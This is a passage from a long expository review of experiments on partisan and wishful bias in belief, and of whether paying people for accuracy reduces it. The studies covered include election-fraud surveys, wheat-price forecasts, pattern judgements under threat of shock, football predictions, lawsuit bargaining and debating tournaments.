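The survey answers were unusually stable, however. About half of the Republicans who blamed fraud said that it had "definitely" decided the election, and the other half said "probably." On a scale where 1 means "definitely," people who chose that answer averaged 0.91 in a follow-up survey. Republicans who had been completely confident of Trump's earlier claim, that millions of people voted illegally in 2016, averaged only 0.64 when asked again. Someone who makes up a convenient answer on the spot would probably change it more often. Loyal cheerleaders might also repeat their answers, but along with the other results, this stability suggests that many Republicans held a settled belief.

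### The economy after the 2024 election

Economic questions produced some of the strongest evidence of expressive responding in earlier experiments, but not in a recent one described in Dolan's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025). After Trump's victory in November 2024, Democrats became much gloomier about the economy and Republicans much more cheerful. In April and May 2025, Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures the government had not yet published. Some could earn a $2 bonus for a correct prediction.

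Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Graham also scored the answers by whether people expected conditions to get better, stay the same or get worse, and the gap on that measure did not shrink.

In the experiment, people who could earn the bonus took longer and were more likely to leave the survey page, apparently to look things up. Participants also wrote down their thoughts before predicting, and the bonus made little difference to what they wrote. People tried harder, but their reasoning did not become noticeably more balanced. Extra effort narrows a partisan gap only if people find or remember something that counts against their first answer.

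These results are hard to reconcile with those of Rholes and Wabitsch, who found a much larger effect of payment on inflation forecasts at about the same time and on the same website. Much of that effect came from extreme forecasts, which would barely change a count of how many people expect things to get better or worse. The bonuses also differed, at up to 10 dollars in one study and 2 dollars in the other.

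Payment can have different effects on different questions in the same survey. In April 2020, Allcott and colleagues offered money for accurate predictions of the number of new COVID-19 cases and of public approval of Trump's handling of the pandemic. According to Malka and Adelman, the money did not narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' predictions of cases, but it cut the gap in their predictions of approval by about half. The same people may therefore have been sincere about the disease while exaggerating the president's popularity or unpopularity.

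### Trust in news among people paid to be accurate

The experiments above test whether people's answers change when money is at stake, but Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, paid everyone and looked for the bias that remained. About 900 Americans who preferred one party to the other answered questions on nine political topics. One question gave the murder rate in 2008, the year before Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

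Each participant then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either "True News," which was always right, or "Fake News," which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent it and had to state the probability that it was True News.

By their own account, participants thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, so the honest source and the lying source were equally likely to send either message, and the message gave no clue about which source had sent it. Someone who reasoned without bias would therefore trust both messages equally. Participants instead thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude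 of the center of the United States, participants' trust in the messages fell between these two levels.

This bias also helped people's mistakes persist. Participants whose guesses were wrong in their party's favor tended to trust the false message that the truth lay even further in that direction. On political topics, participants overall trusted Fake News more than True News.

The payments in Thaler's experiment were too small to show that the bias would persist under a serious penalty. They followed the quadratic rule, so someone who thought the chance was 50 percent but stated 60 percent lost only one point on average, and a point was worth at most a cent. Participants could therefore call a message that favored their party true without believing it, and lose very little. But they also tended to trust messages saying that they had done well on the questions, which gave them no party to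 support. That makes biased reasoning a better explanation than cheering alone. Since everyone was paid, the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have been larger without money.

### Whether people act on what they cheer for

Even when people do misreport their beliefs, Malka and Adelman doubt that they act on what they privately know. The loyalty that makes it pleasant to give the party's answer in a survey also makes it pleasant to vote for the party, and it is harder to go against the party among friends than in a survey. They apply this argument to the supporters who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In their view, most people who say the election was stolen probably believe it, and those who don't are still likely to act on the loyalty that led them to say it.

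Malka and Adelman argue that factual beliefs often justify a political loyalty but do little to cause it. When partisans have to give up one convenient belief, they find another. In an experiment by Martin Bisgaard, people often accepted unwelcome news about the economy but changed their minds about whether the government was responsible for it. In another study, Trump's supporters accepted that he had said false things but kept supporting him. If this is typical, paying people to be accurate about one fact will not do much to make their politics more accurate.

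They also argue that the people who cheer most in surveys are the committed partisans who are least likely to change their vote. The photograph study supports this. Trump voters chose the wrong crowd more often than Clinton voters did, by 9 percentage points among people without a college education and by 25 points among people with one. But this was a small study of one unusual question, and the combined data from 44 studies did not show more cheering among strong partisans or educated people. If anything, treatments meant to reduce expressive responding had a slightly smaller effect on people with graduate degrees than on people with no more than a high school education.

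That finding fits neither explanation of expressive responding well. Strong partisans should be more prone to both cheering and one-sided reasoning, and educated people should be better at thinking of arguments for their party's answer. Since both explanations predict the same pattern, comparing groups of people cannot show which one is right.

The researcher who combined the 44 studies also disputes the idea that unpaid answers are better because they predict behavior better. Someone can march with people who believe the election was stolen without believing it themselves. Counting that person as a believer would improve predictions of who marches, but it would wrongly explain why that person marched.

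Both sides can be right, because Malka and Adelman are mainly concerned with what people will do and their critic with what people believe. The critic's standard is the relevant one for judging whether a wish has distorted someone's belief, because people who misreport are not deceiving themselves. But if payment mainly corrects congenial inference, unpaid answers may be the better guide to political beliefs as well as to behavior, because voters form their opinions without being paid to be accurate.

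## Laboratory experiments that vary the price of a wishful error

Partisans want different things to be true, but they also differ in what they know, whom they trust and what they enjoy saying. Experimenters can remove these other differences in the laboratory by showing everyone the same evidence and deciding at random who gains from which answer. If the groups' answers then differ on average by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what each group stands to gain. The experimenters can then raise the bonus for accuracy and see whether the difference shrinks.

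Giving everyone the same evidence is hard. Mayraz describes an experiment from the 1990s in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and predicted how much money the judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, even though accurate predictions earned money. But both sides may have prepared by looking for arguments in their own favor, and later remembered those best. Their roles would then have changed the evidence they had in mind, which could have biased their predictions without any wishful thinking.

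### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz chose a task that gave people nothing to argue about. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price on a later day, between £4,000 and £16,000. None of the students studied business, finance or economics. About half were "farmers," who would sell wheat at that day's price, and the rest were "bakers," who would buy it. In most sessions, each £1,000 of imaginary profit paid £1 in real money. An accurate forecast earned a separate bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. Everyone made forecasts for the same 12 charts, and one chart was drawn at random for payment.

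On average, farmers forecast wheat prices £452 higher than bakers did, a gap of about 4 percent of the possible range. The forecasts could not affect the price. The price also did not reflect on anyone's abilities, so a wish to think well of oneself does not explain the gap.

Hedging probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Suppose a farmer thinks £10,000 is the most likely price but worries about a lower one. By forecasting £9,000, the farmer gives up some chance of the bonus but is more likely to receive it when the wheat sells badly. A cautious baker, who does worse when the price is high, has a reason to forecast too high. Hedging therefore lowers farmers' forecasts and raises bakers', while wishful thinking does the opposite. After the experiment, 13 students admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their best guess. Mayraz left them out of the main analysis.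 When he included them, the gap fell to £390, as expected if some of them had been hedging.

The gap was larger among the more confident half of the students (£628) than among the less confident half (£276). We would expect the opposite if students had thought the task was hopeless and simply named a price they liked. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support that alternative explanation.

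Raising the bonus did not reduce the bias. The last column of the table shows the fall in bias that Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts, assuming the gap at the £1 bonus is exactly right.

| Maximum bonus | Students | Gap between farmers and bakers | Gap predicted by inverse proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 68 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | 25 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | 39 | £645 | £60 |

Mayraz's test allowed for error in all three gaps, including the first. If the bias fell in inverse proportion to the bonus, results this far from the prediction would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The apparent rise from £298 to £645 could easily be due to chance. Because the groups were small, a fall of up to about £170 between the smallest and largest bonus would also fit the data. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against a steep fall in bias than against a modest one.

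The charts made more difference. The gap was £635 on the six charts where students felt least sure of their forecasts and £269 on the other six. This shows that the experiment could detect a change in bias of a few hundred pounds, though the difference doesn't favor any of the theories described earlier.

### Mixed results with monetary gains

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Mayraz's main finding. In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) ran a modified version online with 181 people and 20 charts, adding a neutral group with neither role. Bakers forecast prices $427 higher than farmers did, so both groups leaned towards the outcome that would hurt them. Only farmers who described themselves as willing to take risks were optimistic.

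Hedging could explain both the reversal and the exception, because people who don't mind risk have little reason to hedge. But hedging only makes sense if there are real profits to protect, and the researchers list only two payments, a $10 reward for accuracy and $8 for taking part. If the wheat profits were imaginary, it is unclear why people leaned towards bad news.

Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, gave people a larger bonus in one of two states of the world, then showed them information about which state was true. On average, they weighted good and bad news about equally. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, argued that a stake in an outcome arouses people, and that they misread this arousal when they judge how likely the outcome is. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce the results supporting this account.

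Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure belief. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, which combined many earlier experiments. The review found that people tended to predict the outcome they wanted, but it found no such tendency when they stated their confidence or the outcome's probability. If two outcomes seem equally likely, someone can predict the one they prefer without distorting any belief.

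In Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, larger payments for accuracy actually made people more optimistic, in many cases moving their answers further from the truth. The payment method suggests a reason. A person states the probability of an event, say 60 percent, and the computer draws a number between 0 and 100. If the draw is below 60, the person wins a prize if the event happens. If the draw is higher, it becomes their percentage chance of winning the prize in a lottery. People do best by reporting honestly. Someone who believes the event has probability *p* then expects to win the prize with probability

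½(1 + *p*²)

People who believe the event has a probability *p* of 0.5 expect a 62.5 percent chance of winning the accuracy prize, and those who believe *p* is 0.8 expect an 82 percent chance. Believing that the event is likely therefore also means expecting a better chance at the prize, and a larger prize makes that expectation more pleasant. But with a larger prize, a mistaken report also costs more. Raising the prize should help to keep people realistic if they mainly weigh that cost, but should make them more optimistic if only the mental effort of fooling themselves restrains them.

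In a draft of *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, Coutts (2015) took the results as support for the mental-effort theory. The published version concludes more cautiously that neither theory explains well how people respond to money. Engelmann's team adds that Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks.

Two studies seem more favorable to the view that costs restrain bias. In an experiment by Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec, published in 2010, participants earned money for correctly guessing which kind of pattern they were about to see, and again for correctly identifying the pattern after seeing it. Their identifications leaned towards their guesses, and Mayraz reports that they leaned further when the larger bonus was for the guess than when it was for the identification. But the experimenters changed both bonuses at once, so we can't tell whether the stake in the outcome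 or the price of an error made the difference. According to Engelmann and colleagues, people's answers also leaned towards their guesses in a control condition that gave them much less reason for wishful thinking. People may have read the pattern as confirming what they already thought.

In the other favorable study, David Armor and Aaron Sackett found in 2006 that people were more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones. This fits the idea that real consequences make people more careful, but people may also picture real events in more detail or expect someone to compare their predictions with the results. They also have a stake in real outcomes, which could have increased wishful thinking. In another experiment, Heather Lench and Peter Ditto offered incentives for accuracy and found no effect on optimism about unpleasant life events.

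### The threat of a shock or a loss

Nearly all the earlier experiments with money offered people gains, but Engelmann's team threatened participants with something unpleasant. Their first four experiments had 1,114 participants, and the version of the paper published in 2024 added a fifth with 600 more.

The first experiment tested 60 people in a laboratory in Amsterdam. Each wore an electrode on the wrist, with the shock adjusted until they rated it 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale. A striped patch tilted slightly to the left or right appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say which way it tilted. Participants knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock during the next eight seconds; otherwise they were safe. The dangerous tilt changed from one set of trials to the next, so a habit of answering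 "left" could not be mistaken for wishful thinking.

The other experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. Participants started with a sum and saw an animation of an exploding money bag each time they lost some of it. One experiment used the same striped patches. Another showed eight patches over four seconds, and participants had to judge which way the patches leaned overall. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

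Across the four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1 percent of harmless patterns and 69.8 percent of threatening ones. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. The table gives the difference in accuracy for each experiment and, in the last column, the largest effect of the higher bonus consistent with the published estimates and their margins of error.

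| Threat | Task | People | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking | Largest reduction that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One striped patch | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points | Nearly all of it |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | One striped patch | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points | About 25% |
| Loss of £1 | Eight striped patches | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points | About 40% |
| Loss of £1 | 100 colored dots | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points | About 45% |

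The larger bonus did not reduce wishful thinking by a statistically significant amount in any of the four experiments. The second experiment is the most informative because it found the most bias. The difference in accuracy was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Payment reduced partisan gaps in surveys by about a third on average, and a reduction of that size would have shown up here. The shock experiment was too small to provide much evidence about the effect of payment.

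Engelmann's team considered whether participants had ignored the bonus. In the second experiment, the larger bonus raised response times by about 4 percent and reported concentration by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Participants noticed the money, but it does not seem to have mattered much to them.

One reason may be that each answer was worth little. The computer picked one of the £8 trials for payment, and there were up to 48 of them, so a correct answer was worth about 17 pence on average. If someone thought a pattern was 55 percent likely to be the threatening one, calling it harmless would lower their chance of being right from 55 to 45 percent, which would cost them less than 2 pence on average.

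The researchers put the total cost of the bias higher, at about 87 pence, or ten minutes' work on the website where they recruited people. They got this figure by comparing accuracy on threatening patterns with accuracy in trials where nobody could lose money. But wishful thinking also produced extra correct answers on the harmless patterns. Across all patterns, accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower when losses were possible, which is worth about 22 pence of an £8 bonus. As the researchers point out, people could not know in advance when the bias would help them, so they still had a financial reason to resist it, though not a large one.

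The wishful thinking does not seem to come from a belief that answering "harmless" would protect participants. The instructions said that it would not, and in a later test 81 percent correctly said that only the pattern determined losses. These people showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking and those who answered wrongly showed 9.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear also did not simply make people worse at the task. If it had, accuracy would have been highest in trials where nobody could lose money. Instead, accuracy in those trials was lower than on harmless patterns and higher than on threatening ones, as expected if a threat pushes people's answers towards the safe pattern.

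The fifth experiment tested whether losses matter more than gains. Some participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time one of the patterns appeared. Others started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time the favorable pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Participants facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while those facing gains were about 5 points less accurate on the patterns that paid them.

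Hedging may again explain the reversal. Someone who says they did not see the favorable pattern might still earn the accuracy bonus if the gain does not come. Among participants who said they liked risk, the reversal was small and could have been due to chance. This makes Huseynov's result less surprising, but doesn't explain why Mayraz found optimism in people who also stood to gain. The fifth experiment used one fixed bonus, so it can't show whether gains and losses change people's response to payment.

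### Whether payment works by improving the evidence

Wishful thinking did decrease in all four experiments when the patterns were easier to identify. In the shock experiment, the difference in accuracy was about 8 points for the least tilted patches, which were the hardest, and about 2.5 points for the others. Because the researchers controlled the difficulty, this is good evidence that clearer information reduces wishful thinking.

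Engelmann's team concluded that payment helps only when it leads people to get clearer information. A larger bonus can't do much for someone who has seen a patch for 150 milliseconds, however hard they concentrate afterwards. In the dot task, people who wanted to be right could count the dots, and the larger bonus raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. It made no clear difference to accuracy in the first three experiments.

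When the researchers asked afterwards whether people had counted the dots, 9 percent said always, 38 percent said sometimes and 53 percent said never. Response times support these answers. People who always counted took 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 for those who sometimes counted and 3.1 for those who never did. The larger bonus significantly reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, but not among people who never did. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little bias at either bonus.

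A larger bonus could reduce a person's average bias without making them more honest with themselves. Suppose they have a bias of 10 points when judging the dots by eye and none when counting them. With a small bonus they count a fifth of the displays, so their average bias is 8 points. With a large bonus they count half, and the average falls to 5, though their judgements by eye are as biased as before.

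To fit all these results, the researchers revised their model. In the new version, people can fool themselves without penalty up to a limit but no further, and the limit depends on how clear the evidence is. People already at the limit don't respond to a larger bonus or a larger threatened loss. This explains why the larger loss made participants more anxious but not significantly more biased. The revised model is harder to reconcile with the team's finding that people who reported more anxiety tended to show more wishful thinking, but that correlation was weak, and the limit may differ from person to person.

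The evidence from the people who counted has a serious weakness, because they chose to count. Everyone saw both bonuses, so the comparison between small and large bonuses still involves the same people. But anyone whom the larger bonus persuaded to start counting joined the "sometimes" group for that reason, so the group's results can't show what would have happened if the others had counted too. Counting may also have reduced the bias by distracting people from the threat rather than by giving them better information. Or the people who counted may have been more conscientious in general, and more careful about wishful thinking as well.

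The significant effect in the middle group could also be due to chance. The researchers tested three groups, and even if the bonus changed no one's bias, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least one significant result. Nor does finding a significant effect in one group but not in another establish that the effect differs between them.

A stronger test would control who gets the better evidence, for example by letting some people count the dots and hiding them from others after two seconds, with small and large bonuses in both groups. Huseynov and colleagues did something close to the first half of this with working cattle producers. They assigned the producers to be buyers or sellers, showed them videos of 18 bulls, and offered $10 for forecasting a bull's market price to within $500. Producers who had only the video were optimistic, but the bias disappeared among those who also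 received standard estimates of the bull's breeding value. The producers were experienced and were judging something they trade in, so the effect of clearer evidence is probably not limited to striped patches. But the experiment did not vary the reward, so it doesn't show that payment would have led producers to look up the estimates themselves.

The main support for the first step, that payment leads to better evidence, is therefore the small rise in accuracy in the dot task. The second step, that better evidence reduces bias, has much more support. Together, the two steps make the researchers' explanation plausible. It also fits Mayraz's results, since the Oxford students could do little to make a price chart more informative.

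In the political surveys, payment often narrowed partisan gaps without making answers much more accurate, whereas in the first three pattern experiments it improved neither accuracy nor bias. That difference is expected if payment reduces bias in surveys partly by discouraging misreporting, because someone judging the tilt of a patch has no party to support and nothing to gain by misreporting. But survey respondents can also search their memories for longer, while people judging a patch can't examine it again once it has vanished from the screen. The comparison therefore makes misreporting a more likely explanation for the survey results but doesn't rule out more careful thought.

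### Small sums and eight-second waits

The largest bonus in any of these experiments was €20, and random selection made each answer worth much less. People who ignore a penny might still think carefully to protect a month's wages, but raising the reward may not help. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 students in Nairobi no incentive, an ordinary laboratory payment or a very large one. The largest payment increased the time they took by 40 percent but improved their answers slightly or not at all. These results fit Kunda's point that effort does not help people who know no better method. But the study tested ordinary reasoning errors, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, and the students had no reason to want the wrong answer, so it does not show whether large sums would reduce wishful thinking.

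The pattern experiments also gave people few chances to learn. Participants weren't told after each answer whether it was right, but they could sometimes work it out, because only a threatening pattern could lead to a shock or loss. Someone who called a pattern harmless and then lost money knew the answer was wrong. Yet the researchers tested whether shocks and losses changed the bias on later trials and found no effect in any of the four experiments.

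This is a limited difficulty for the theory that outcomes correct wishful thinking. The analysis covered all shocks and losses, including those that came after a correct answer. Participants who noticed a mistake might have blamed the brief glimpse of the pattern rather than their own hopes. Most errors on threatening patterns brought no bad outcome, because the shock or loss followed only a third of the time. The bias also did not fade consistently with practice. In the shock experiment, it fell by more than half from the first half to the second, though that drop could be due to chance. In the experiment with the eight patches, it grew.

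Participants also could not avoid seeing the pattern or prevent the harm, whereas someone who finds a lump can put off the examination or seek treatment. Engelmann's team suggests testing whether wishful thinking shrinks when people can pay to avert the threat. The length of the wait before the possible harm could also matter, because a participant who mistook a dangerous pattern for a harmless one gained at most eight seconds of relief.

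## Experiments with larger rewards and loyalties people already hold

The farmers and bakers in Mayraz's experiment had wanted a high or low wheat price for only a few minutes before they made their forecasts, and most correct answers in Engelmann's pattern experiments earned pennies. Someone who has supported a football team since childhood has wanted it to win for much longer, and may need a much larger reward to set that wish aside.

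### Fifty dollars for naming a winner

In *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey asked 770 fans of American professional football to predict the winner of an upcoming game early in the 2010 season. About half were "partisans," who predicted a game involving their favorite team. The rest were "neutrals," whose game involved neither their favorite team nor their least favorite. A correct prediction earned some fans a $5 gift certificate and others a $50 one. Each fan made only one prediction, so the whole prize depended on it.

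Partisans picked their own team 81.0 percent of the time when the prize was $5 and 75.7 percent when it was $50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These percentages don't measure bias directly, because some fans had good reason to expect a win. Las Vegas oddsmakers favored the teams of 54.5 percent of the partisans, so that share would have picked their own team if everyone had followed the oddsmakers. The neutrals are a better comparison because they judged similar matchups with no team in the game. Fans of favored teams had 4.5 times the neutrals' odds of picking the favored team, and fans of weaker teams had about a fifth of the neutrals' odds. For example, if 75 percent of neutrals picked the favored team, about 93 percent of its fans and 38 percent of its opponent's fans would pick it.

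A fan who gives their team a 40 percent chance of winning but still picks it to win loses, on average, a fifth of the prize, which is 1 dollar with the small prize and 10 dollars with the large one. Few of these fans seem to have been like the people Caplan describes, who become sensible once a mistake costs them a little money.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If every fan had followed the odds, 54.5 percent would have picked their own team. The excess of loyal predictions over that baseline fell by a fifth, but the sample was small enough that the true fall could have been as large as half. Payment narrowed partisan gaps in surveys by a third on average, which is well within that range. The surveys also compared some payment with none, whereas every football fan could earn at least 5 dollars, so anyone willing to give up a loyal prediction for a few dollars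 may already have done so.

Simmons and Massey also checked whether optimism persisted among fans who seemed to mean what they said. After making their predictions, 313 of the 770 met all four of these conditions:

- They gave their predicted winner more than a 50 percent chance.
- They said they would be more surprised if that team lost than if it won.
- They rated their motivation to be accurate at 7 out of 7.
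- They said they genuinely believed the team would win.

Even in this group, fans of favored teams were more likely than neutrals to name the favored team, and fans of weaker teams were less likely to. The bias was somewhat smaller than in the full sample, which suggests that a few of the other fans had named their team out of loyalty rather than belief. The check makes sincere optimism more likely but doesn't prove it, because the four follow-up questions were unpaid and a fan could have answered those out of loyalty too.

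Hedging could explain some of the small drop in loyal predictions, since 50 dollars is a better consolation for a defeat than 5. If so, the larger prize changed beliefs even less than it changed predictions.

It is also unclear how much of the optimism came from wishing. Fans choose their teams, and they probably read more about their own team's strengths than about its opponent's. This one-sided information could lead a fan to expect too many wins even if wishing had no effect on the prediction. Experimenters can't easily assign people a lifelong loyalty, but they can assign participants a side to argue for and control what those participants read.

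### Plaintiffs, defendants and a judge's award

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments on why people fail to settle lawsuits. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one from 1995. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for 100,000 dollars. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a real judge who had read the same material awarded, and earned a dollar for coming within 5,000 dollars of the actual award of 30,560 dollars.

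The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with 1 real dollar standing for 10,000 dollars in the case. If they failed, the defendant paid the judge's award, worth 3.06 real dollars, and each side owed 2.50 dollars in legal fees. That left the plaintiff with 56 cents and the defendant with 4.44 of the 10 dollars provided at the start. Settling for the same amount in the first round would have left the plaintiff with 3.06 dollars and the defendant with 6.94. Mispredicting the award could therefore cost each of them more than the accuracy bonus.

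Across the series, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants', and pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle. That link alone does not show that bias prevents settlement, because an aggressive person might both guess high and refuse to compromise. The 1995 experiment therefore varied whether people learned their role before or after reading the testimony. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this work that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and causes negotiations to fail.

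Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment. As before, pairs who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favored no effect. The researchers still consider the replication successful, because the effect was in the same direction and the self-serving weight people gave to legal arguments accounted for the fall in settlements. The safest conclusion is that roles bias people's judgement of a case but have a smaller and less certain effect on whether they settle.

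A dollar is a small reward, and none of these experiments compared it with a larger one. Accuracy may not have been the most profitable goal either. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a model by Farmer and Pecorino in which optimism about a trial commits a bargainer to turning down low offers. This can improve their bargaining position, even though more cases end in a trial. Like the overconfident student in Bénabou and Tirole's model, the bargainer may benefit from the belief because of what it makes them do.

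### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Telling people to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias more than the payment did. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. They too had an incentive to guess the judge's award accurately. Before guessing, half of the pairs read that people often overlook such weaknesses, and each person in those pairs then had to list some.

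| | Usual instructions | Listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal costs in the case | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which had no effect. Those people expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. Listing weaknesses made people look for facts they would otherwise have skipped. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people tend to give up early when they search for flaws in something they like. Payment gives people a reason to keep searching, but they may not realize that they have stopped too soon.

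The difference depends on only a handful of negotiations, since ten pairs failed to settle, nine of them under the usual instructions. The instruction also said that judges tend to award plaintiffs less, and make defendants pay more, than they expect, so both sides could tell which way to adjust their guesses. Landeo concludes from a wider set of studies that the bias generally persists despite attempts to correct it and experience of litigation.

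Spending more time on a case doesn't seem to remove the bias. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied law students in moot court contests, practice appeals in which organizers assign sides at random. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought the law favored the side they had represented. According to Spamann (2024), the median student had worked on the case for more than 30 hours over several weeks. The most overconfident students tended to receive lower marks for their advocacy, so their confidence does not seem to have made them more persuasive in writing.

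Professionals are harder to study because nobody assigns their clients at random. ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* describes a survey of 481 American lawyers with cases due for trial within a year. Each stated a minimum goal for the case and how confident they were of reaching it, and 44 percent later fell short. The researchers found that the lawyers had been overconfident, which the failure rate alone would not show, since lawyers who were 56 percent confident should fall short 44 percent of the time. Lawyers may choose cases they believe in, or talk up their chances to attract clients.

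Babcock and Loewenstein report self-serving judgements of fairness among real negotiators too, in a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other school districts were relevant comparisons. As Autor points out, the negotiators may have answered strategically.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Debating competitions randomly assign positions to people who badly want to win. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and assigned teams at random to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research.

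Just before their debate began, the debaters stated how likely it was that a fact helpful to one side was true, and how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the other debates taking place at the same time. Because the second question excluded their own debate, confidence in their own speaking skills could not affect the answer. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

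After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion rated facts that helped it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not clearly change either gap. In the two online tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was still detectable on the second day, at the end of the preliminary rounds.

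Schwardmann and colleagues also compared debaters whose politics matched the motion with debaters whose politics did not. The two groups' factual beliefs differed by 4.6 points before the debate and 1.4 points after it. Holding a side for 15 minutes therefore affected debaters' factual beliefs at least as much as their politics did. But most of the debaters were fairly liberal, and some motions did not divide people along left-right lines, so the comparison probably understates the influence of politics among the general public.

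In the online tournaments, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy at random between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish the claim in the paper's abstract that self-persuasion is robust to a tenfold increase in incentives.

| Difference between the two sides | 5-euro prize | 50-euro prize | Changes that fit the data |
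|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.5 points | 8.1 points | From a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7 |
| Confidence that the side will win elsewhere | 9.0 points | 5.0 points | From a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1 |

The best estimate is that the larger prize removed almost half the bias in confidence, and the data are compatible with its removing all of it. The best estimate for bias in factual beliefs is a slight rise, though the data are also compatible with a fall of about two-thirds. The experiment gives no clear evidence that payment reduces bias, but it can't rule out a large reduction.

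The prize also gave debaters little financial reason to be more accurate. The judges of the debates, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend, would have won a prize about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the debaters. On a 50-euro question, that difference is worth 2 euros, and only one such question per debater counted for payment. Winning the debate probably mattered more to most debaters.

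Believing in their side may even have helped the debaters, since those whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew received higher scores. The overconfident law students did not. The results may differ because speakers have to sound convinced, while writers have to anticipate objections.

Experience only partly reduced the bias. Debaters with below-median experience showed a 10-point gap in factual beliefs, compared with 4 points among the more experienced, but both groups were equally biased about which side would win in other debates. The judges, most of whom presumably knew the effect from their own debating, predicted its average size fairly well, so the bias persists even though members of the community know about it.

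Part of the cause seems to be how debaters prepare. They think of more arguments for their own side, then fail to allow for having looked harder on that side. Mayraz saw the same problem in lawsuit experiments, and it means that the results don't measure wishful thinking alone. But the problem is realistic, since lawyers, managers and politicians also collect arguments for one side in their work.

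Assignment to a side moved answers by an average of 0.18 standard deviations across the two belief measures and a choice between charities. That is about a fifth of the average effect in seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. In the bargaining experiment, the effect on guesses about the judge had also shrunk, from 0.93 standard deviations in 1995 to 0.39 in the replication. Early experiments may exaggerate how far a role distorts belief, because journals are more likely to publish striking results and laboratory researchers can pick topics that produce large effects.

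### A month's income for a correct answer

The largest prizes in these experiments were about 50 dollars or euros. Enke and colleagues offered some of their student participants in Nairobi 130 dollars for a correct answer and others 1.30 dollars. The median student's income was about 120 dollars a month. Each student answered two questions for money, and the researchers paid for one of them, chosen at random.

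In one problem, participants had to state the chance that a 40-year-old woman who tests positive in breast cancer screening has the disease. Of women that age, 1 percent have it. The test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 have cancer and test positive, while about 95 test positive without having it, so the chance is 8 in 103, or just under 8 percent. Most people guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is.

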